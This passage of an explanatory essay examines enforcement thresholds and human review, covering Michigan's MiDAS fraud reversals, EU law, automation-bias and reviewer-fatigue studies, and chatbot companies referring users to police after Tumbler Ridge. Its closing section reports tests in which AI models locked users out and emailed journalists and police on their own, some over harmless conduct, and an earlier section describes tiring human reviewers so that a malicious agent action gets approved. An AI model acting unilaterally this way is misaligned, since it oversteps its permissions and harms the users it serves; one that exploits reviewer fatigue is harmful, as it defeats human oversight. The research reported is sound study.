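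The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against people who had not appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the fully automated findings from those that the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
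|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure covers many more cases and is the better estimate for the automated findings as a whole.

The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but the investigators may not explain the whole difference. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that the computer referred may have differed from the start. Even with an investigator involved, a reversal rate of 44% is terrible. Human involvement, at least as Michigan practised it, left thousands of people with a fraud finding that the state couldn't defend.

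One reason is that the staff relied on the same faulty evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains the reversals among about 14,500 cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged annual income. In another 15%, contacting the claimant was enough to turn up information that changed the outcome.

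A fault in importing data also often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The reversal rates probably overstate how often the accusations were false. The agency reversed the cases that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't, so some fraud probably went unpunished. It was still the agency's job to have the evidence before it accused anyone.

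In most of the fraud findings reversed in the full review, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to cheat. Software that compares wage records with benefit claims can find a discrepancy, but the records rarely show why it arose, so no cut-off solves this problem. The agency could have let MiDAS send a letter about the discrepancy and left any finding of fraud to someone who had read the claimant's reply.

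The right to appeal did little to correct the errors. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%. The agency eventually reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed and had to refund more than $20.8 million. An operator that sanctions people automatically and relies on appeals to find the mistakes should expect to miss most of them.

### What European law allows

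Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

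Stopping someone's benefits clearly has a legal effect. Closing a case in a suspect's favour usually has no comparable effect on that person, so Article 22 mostly permits the asymmetry found in breast screening. A short hold on one payment falls between these two, and whether it is legal probably depends on how much harm it does.

Adding a human to the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Similarly, if reviewers follow an AI agent's flag almost every time, a court could treat the flag as the decision. The ruling could also make a vendor responsible for scores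 that its customers act on.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

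The Digital Services Act has separate rules for online platforms, with exemptions for small companies. A platform may use software to remove a post or suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, but it must give the user reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and software may not make it alone. People who reported content can use the same procedure if the platform rejects their report, so an agent that closes reports by itself can also create work for human staff.

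The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used by police and those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The credit-scoring category excludes software that detects financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system, and the organisations using them must assign competent staff to do so. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

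These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also confirms a grace period for models of a system on the market before the new dates, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A benefits agency that wants software to stop payments by itself therefore has another year before the AI Act's oversight rules apply, but it already needs a legal basis under Article 22.

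## Testing and staffing human review

The worked examples assume a reviewer who confirms 90% of real violations and clears 95% of innocent people. A human reviewer is a second test, so an operator has to measure the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity as it would for software. People's accuracy is also less stable than software's, because it changes with what the agent has told them and with the mix and number of cases in their queue.

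### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
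|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestion is called automation bias. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that resembles an agent flagging an innocent person. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to real tools. The table also compares only right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

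In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool on scans of healthy women that it had wrongly marked, which would be unexpected if readers simply followed its marks. Low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan on which the tool's marks scored only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked that scan when working alone, and two did with the tool. The study was small, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than in routine screening. With a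 more typical mix of cases, AI support has often helped, as it did in the MASAI trial and in the laboratory study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025).

Reviewers' experience matters most when the AI raises a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. An operator that staffs its review queue with temporary workers should expect more of its agent's false alarms to get past review.

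### People checking AI agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports little research on how people oversee AI agents in real work. Most experiments use artificial tasks, and the recent ones mainly involve coding agents and personal assistants.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents didn't help.

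A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model had escalated, which included all 7 that went beyond the request. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask for permission.

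| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Decide what a model escalates | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Write standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, since 88% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment.

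Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. A reviewer who sees only a risk score and an account number is similarly uninformed. But a better display may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

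### Rare violations are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

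Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they inserted 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, where only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they thought the patients were real.

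*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from everything else about as well as when targets were common. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

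Reviewers in effect move their own cut-off as the mix of cases in their queue changes, so accuracy measured on one queue applies only to similar queues. On the payment platform, 8% of the accounts that the first test marks are fraudulent, compared with 62% of those that both automated checks mark. A reviewer who moves from the first queue to the second will probably confirm more frauds, but also suspend a larger share of the honest customers.

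The effect is stronger when people learn after each case whether they were right. Without feedback, people who classify borderline examples can drift the other way and start to include milder ones as clear examples become rare. Caruso and colleagues note that this rarely happens in visual search. A moderation team that has removed most threats could begin to treat rudeness as a threat. Giving reviewers written definitions and regular examples with known answers may prevent that.

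### How workload affects reviewers

Long sessions don't necessarily make experts less accurate. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers and the mammograms of more than a million English women. After 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, readers were finding cancers at the same rate as at the start. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and they had fewer false alarms. An earlier Norwegian study, however, found that cancer detection fell slightly, by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

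The English readers set their own pace and chose their own breaks, which a reviewer with an hourly quota can't do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight. Approval fatigue occurs when people see too many requests and start approving them without looking.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. A reviewer with capacity *C* who has already handled *ℓ* cases catches a dangerous action with probability

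$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, but catches only half of dangerous actions after 50 cases and 20% from 65 onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by coding agents and labelled 83 of them dangerous. The agent escalated actions above a threshold risk score to the reviewer and carried out the rest.

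| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can tire a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a malicious one. If the agent escalates 88% of harmless actions, sending 50 of them first gives a hidden malicious action a 40% chance of approval. If the agent escalates 26%, the attacker needs to send about 100 before the attack begins to work. Fraudsters could tire a review team in the same way by flooding it with dummy accounts.

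Turan's simulation involved no human reviewers, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers become less accurate as they tire. The English radiologists showed no comparable decline, so the table is a poor guide to staffing. An operator could measure how workload affects its own reviewers by comparing their accuracy on quiet and busy days.

### Why a lower threshold can catch fewer violations

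Flagging too many cases can also reduce the number of violations caught, because reviewers have less time for each case. Suppose a team can properly judge 200 cases a day. At a strict threshold, the agent flags 200 cases, of which 100 are real violations. At a lower threshold, it flags 1,000, of which 140 are real. Careful reviewers confirm 90% of real violations and clear 95% of innocent people. Assume that reviewers who rush through all 1,000 cases confirm only 50% and clear only 85%. The team then confirms 70 real violations instead of 90, and wrongly finds 129 innocent people in violation instead of 5.

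| Policy | Violations caught per day | Innocent people wrongly sanctioned per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, every case judged carefully | 90 | 5 |
| Lower threshold, 200 cases judged in random order | 25 | 9 |
| Lower threshold, all 1,000 rushed | 70 | 129 |
| Lower threshold, the 200 highest scores judged first | 90 | 5 |

Reviewers who rush will catch more violations than the strict threshold does only if they still confirm more than 64% of the real ones (90 of 140). Even then, rushing would probably harm many more innocent people. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first avoids the loss but gains nothing from the lower threshold. It also leaves 800 cases a day unread, so after a five-day week the team would need another four weeks to clear the backlog.

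The flagging threshold has to reflect reviewers' capacity as well as harm. When reviewers are fully occupied, each extra flag takes up time they could have spent on a case more worth reviewing.

### Independent reviewers and arbitration

When the two readers of a mammogram in the NHS breast screening programme disagree, a third reader or a group decides. The table shows how this arrangement could affect the reviewer's results in the worked examples if the reviewers' errors were independent.

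| Rule for imposing a sanction | Real violations confirmed | Innocent people cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 95% |
| Both reviewers must confirm | 81% | 99.8% |
| Either reviewer can confirm | 99% | 90.3% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 97.2% | 99.3% |

Arbitration improves both figures but takes more reviewer time. If half the flags are real, each case needs an average of 2.1 reviews, so a team that can do 200 reviews a day can decide only about 93 cases. Operators should probably reserve arbitration for severe sanctions.

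Real screening results are broadly consistent with this. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that, among 28,636 women, sensitivity was 94.8% with two readers and 87.8% with one, with almost the same specificity. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader found 82 more cancers in 99,013 screens but caused 530 more false alarms. A second reviewer also tends to miss what the first missed, at least for rare targets in laboratory searches.

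### Hiding the first opinion

A second opinion is worth less if the reviewer has seen the first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers of mammograms in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 33% of the time if they could see the decision and 39% if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

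When second readers could not see the first reader's decision, the positive predictive value was slightly higher (22.1% compared with 20.6%) and the cancer detection rate was about the same. But first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded, so some of the difference probably came from the screening centres.

The evidence for hiding an AI's score is weaker. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own view before opening the AI's output and to record every disagreement. Researchers are still testing whether it is better to show the output immediately or on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

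In enforcement, hiding the score isn't enough, because the reviewer still knows the agent flagged the case. The operator can mix the flagged cases with some of the closed cases it already sends to investigators as a random sample. Reviewers should record a decision before they see the score and any change afterwards, so the operator can check whether those changes made decisions better or worse.

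### Inserting cases with known answers

Evans and colleagues inserted scans into radiologists' normal work and suggested that hospitals could do the same for routine quality checks. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted scan, and the researchers kept the results out of the official records. An enforcement team could likewise test its reviewers with old cases under new names, as long as confirming a test case can't trigger a real sanction.

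The test cases should include innocent people whom the agent scored highly, such as customers who later won an appeal, because reviewers could easily clear ordinary honest accounts and still uphold most of the agent's mistakes. If reviewers clear 190 of 200 of these innocent people, the 95% interval for their specificity is roughly 91% to 97%. At four cases a day, collecting 200 takes 50 working days.

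Inserted cases are better for measuring accuracy than for improving it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search for rare letters and blurred discs, and added enough known targets that 44% of images contained one. In the more realistic experiment, which used discs, these volunteers found more targets than pairs of ordinary searchers but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial.

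### Time and authority to overrule

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Chen and Howe describe research in which forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task. Reviewers need enough time to get new evidence, for example by phoning the customer, but a minimum time per case would not ensure that they get it.

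Evidence about giving reviewers authority to overrule the agent is mostly indirect. In MASAI, radiologists declined to recall 61% of the women the AI rated as most suspicious, so experts who make the final decision will often overrule a machine. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiology society, that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. But if a manager questions only the reviewers who overrule the agent, they will feel pressure to agree with it. The operator should examine a sample of decisions that agree with the agent as well as decisions that overrule it.

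### Does a human in the loop make a decision safe?

A person's approval doesn't make a decision safe. Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator. A high approval rate can also hide mistakes. If reviewers approve suspending 97% of the payment platform's top 400 accounts, 100 of which are honest, they clear only 12 accounts and suspend at least 88 honest customers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. An operator that trains its agent on such approvals will reinforce the agent's mistakes.

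Human review does add something, however. In Yan's experiment, people who decided every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of those the task required. If an enforcement reviewer were equally accurate, confirming 60% of violations and clearing 94% of innocent people, flagging would be the best response at probabilities between 0.56 and 0.94, using the earlier weights for harm and cost. For the reviewer in the worked example, the range was 0.41 to 0.98.

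When human reviewers are less accurate, the threshold at which the agent should act alone is lower. An operator could therefore use poor review as an excuse to remove human review, even though better staffing might have made it worth keeping. Before giving the agent more authority, the operator should find out whether reviewers make mistakes because the cases are hard or because they have too little time and information.

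## Setting a threshold for reporting people to the police

Companies that run AI chatbots sometimes find conversations in which a user seems to be planning to kill people, and have to decide whether to tell the police. This threshold is especially hard to set because mass attacks are extremely rare and the evidence is usually text that could be fiction, anger or a real plan. A police visit or an arrest can also do serious harm. The company has no easy way to confirm its suspicion either, since it learns little by asking a user whether a threat was genuine, whereas a bank can ask a customer about a suspicious payment.

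### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. Staff had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

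On 10 February 2026, the same person killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured about two dozen others before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account to get around the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

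Accounts of the decision conflict. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and management decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Victims' families, people who were at the school and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. According to Bond's (2026) *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the newer complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and wanted to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. No court has tested the allegations.

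The lesson from this case depends on which side of the dispute is right. If investigators applied the written criteria and the account did not meet them, the criteria may have been too strict. If managers overruled the investigators, the real threshold was whatever those managers would accept, and rewording the criteria would not change it.

The chat logs may settle some of this. On 3 December a judge in California ordered them released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). But people who read the logs will know what the shooter did next, and may see later conversations that reviewers in June 2025 could not. A fairer test would be to mix the conversations from June 2025 with similar ones from users who never hurt anybody, and ask experienced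 threat assessors who don't know the outcomes which ones they would report.

### Why OpenAI could ban the user without reporting her

Reporting a user to the police should have a higher threshold than banning her. A harmless person who is wrongly banned loses a chatbot account and can appeal, but a wrong police report can lead to a search, an arrest or a job loss, which an appeal to OpenAI can't undo. Some accounts will fall between the two thresholds, so banning a user without reporting her isn't necessarily inconsistent.

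But the ban did little to protect anyone. She opened another account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return failed to find it. Even when a ban works, the company can no longer see what the person writes. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT to plan an attack, but an operator shouldn't count it as a response to the danger the person poses to others.

OpenAI has since added milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations that show signs a user is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their child's also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. Software can reasonably end a conversation by itself, because a mistake does the user very little harm. Alerting a family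 may bring help sooner than the police could, but it is riskier, since the first people killed in Tumbler Ridge were the shooter's own relatives.

### How the referral criteria changed

Soon after the shooting, The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter of 26 February described looser criteria. Staff could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the June 2025 account today, the company would refer it. Some of these changes began before the shooting, since the company had started working with the experts several months before the letter.

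OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would give the police direct contacts, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. Those thresholds matter as much as the referral criteria, because staff never see an account that the software doesn't flag.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the full procedure. Software searches for signs of harmful activity. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

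The standard is therefore still "imminent and credible", but the evidence that can satisfy it has changed. This leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so a reviewer who thought in June 2025 that nothing was about to happen was probably right. If the same account would now qualify, either "imminent" covers dangers that are months away or reviewers no longer require it. Written criteria should give a time period, such as a serious risk of violence within a year, so that all reviewers apply the same one.

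### What one missed case can show

Tumbler Ridge proves that OpenAI's procedure could miss a future killer even after staff had reviewed the account, but it doesn't show where the threshold should be. Breast screening programmes also miss cancers. One interval cancer is a good reason to recheck that woman's earlier scan, but a programme would need results from many thousands of women to tell whether recalling more women would do more good than harm.

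OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the account is also weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. A rule to report everyone who asks about guns would have caught her too. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI could count them by applying the criteria to the cases its staff reviewed that month, then check news and court records for violence by the people concerned.

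### The argument for a very low threshold

The usual threshold is *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *H* is the harm of reporting a harmless person and *B* is the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that a report would prevent it. This threshold supports the families who think OpenAI waited for too much evidence. The table shows its value under two views of how bad an attack is.

| Chance that a report prevents the attack | Attack 1,000 times as bad as a wrong report | Attack 10,000 times as bad |
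|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |

All of these thresholds are far below the 90% threshold for suspending a payment account. If police can prevent one attack in ten and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong report, a company should report anyone with more than a 1% chance of carrying out an attack. Someone who names a target, a weapon and a date probably poses a greater risk than that, so criteria that require all three will miss people worth reporting. OpenAI's looser criteria are easy to defend on this basis.

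By the same arithmetic, a company that set a 1% threshold would accept reporting about 100 harmless people for each future attacker, and about 1,000 for each attack prevented. Whoever sets the threshold should be willing to defend those numbers in public.

The result also depends heavily on what the police can do. British Columbia argues in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That may be true, but nobody knows what officers would have done in June 2025 with some alarming conversations and no crime to charge. If they could only talk to the person and leave, a report might prevent very few attacks, and the threshold would be several times higher. More reports also leave officers less time for each one, so lowering the threshold can make every report less effective.

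Also, nobody can check such small probabilities. Suppose a company refers 200 people and none of them attacks anyone. Even if the referrals had no effect on their behaviour, the true rate of future attackers among such people could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%, a range that includes most of the thresholds in the table. Referrals do affect behaviour, which makes the rate even harder to estimate. A reviewer's estimate that a user has a 1% chance of violence may be sensible, but the company can't calibrate it as it would a fraud score.

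### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI's post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October 2026, disclosed that the company had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, this is about one user in a million or fewer, which could still be too many or too few. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of referrals that led to arrests or charges. Without earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria doubled the number of referrals or barely changed it.

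OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports about two cases. One involved cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and then had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

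He may have been dangerous, and the referral may have saved a child. But the case is still in dispute, and OpenAI chose it to illustrate its success. The lawyer's complaint also shows why a referral should include both sides of the conversation. A violent message can mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested a crime story.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, also reports users. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony under a law against written threats of mass shootings. She later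 said that she uses AI like a "diary".

That conversation included a named target and a weapon, so it might well have met OpenAI's old criteria, and we can learn little from it about the effect of looser ones. It does show how hard it is to judge whether a referral was justified. Writing the threat may itself be a crime, so a conviction would not show that she would have shot anyone. If she was only venting, the arrest would be needless enforcement, even if a court finds her guilty.

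### The figures a company would need to publish

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It hasn't committed to including particular figures. The table lists the figures an outsider would need to judge OpenAI's threshold.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts that the software marks | How many people's conversations come under suspicion |
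| Accounts that staff review, and how many they clear | Whether reviewers have time to judge each case |
| Accounts that staff refer, by country and type of threat | How a change of criteria affects practice |
| What the police found, such as a weapon, a target or nothing | How often a referral pointed to real danger |
| Arrests, days in custody, injuries and lost jobs among people wrongly reported | How much harm a wrong report does |
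| Violence by people whom staff cleared or the software never marked | What the procedure misses |

Some of these are easy to produce. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already gives a count of the company's child-safety reports, which was 126,597 for the first half of 2026. OpenAI must also know how many accounts it reviews. It is harder to learn what the police found, because officers may never tell the company. A company could ask for a short standard reply to each referral, and governments could require the police to send one.

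Data on harm to people wrongly reported are the least likely to emerge without outside pressure. Someone cleared after a police visit may not know which company reported them, and has good reason not to talk about it. An independent body could contact a sample of these people in confidence. To find violence by people the software never marked, investigators have to start from attacks and check whether the attacker had an account, much as screening programmes trace interval cancers.

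### The case for reporting earlier and the case against

The families' argument rests on more than hindsight. OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and its staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban. The company could have made a report without searching anyone new. Canadian ministers pressed the same point when they met OpenAI in February.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to the company choosing the threshold at all. Marple told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them, and wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. A law would at least make the threshold public. If it punished companies for missing threats but not for mistaken reports, they would probably report more than it required.

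Companies already have a reason to over-report. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are about a report OpenAI didn't make, and a harmless person who gets a frightening visit from the police will rarely have the money or evidence to sue. Without some penalty for careless reports, legal departments will tend to see each additional report as protection with no downside.

Mistaken reports can do lasting damage. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. Google reported him, and the police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as The New York Times revealed the following year. The police could check his innocent explanation, but someone reported for writing a violent paragraph would find it harder to prove that it was only a fantasy.

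Reporting may also stop people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting others may tell a chatbot before anyone else, and the chatbot can encourage them to see a doctor. If they expect a police visit, they may say nothing. Therapists have faced this problem since the 1970s, when a Californian court ruled that they must protect people whom a patient threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted such rules at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment.

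That is one observational study, and 5% seems a lot when few killers are in therapy. Losing conversations with a chatbot may also matter less, because a chatbot is no substitute for a therapist. Still, a stricter reporting rule could in principle lead to more deaths, and the people harmed would never appear in any count of referrals. A company could look for this harm by surveying users about what they avoid discussing, before and after it announces a change of policy.

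The best case is for a position between these, in which companies report sooner when staff have found specific signs of danger, but limit what happens next. When there is no sign of a weapon or a target, a company could ask the police to send officers trained in mental health for a welfare check. It could also state in each referral what it doesn't know, such as whether the text is fiction. Both steps would reduce the harm of a wrong report and so justify a lower threshold.

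### Should a model report people on its own initiative?

In the Florida case, software found the conversation and people decided to report it. An AI model that can send emails or use the internet could contact the authorities itself, and some models have done so in tests.

Anthropic described this behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's capabilities and risks. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

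Later tests suggest the worry is justified. In October 2025 Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations with AI models to look for troubling behaviour. Some models tried to report companies for explicitly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. The researchers suspected that the models were following familiar story patterns more than weighing harm. A model that does this would raise false alarms when harmless conduct resembles a scandal.

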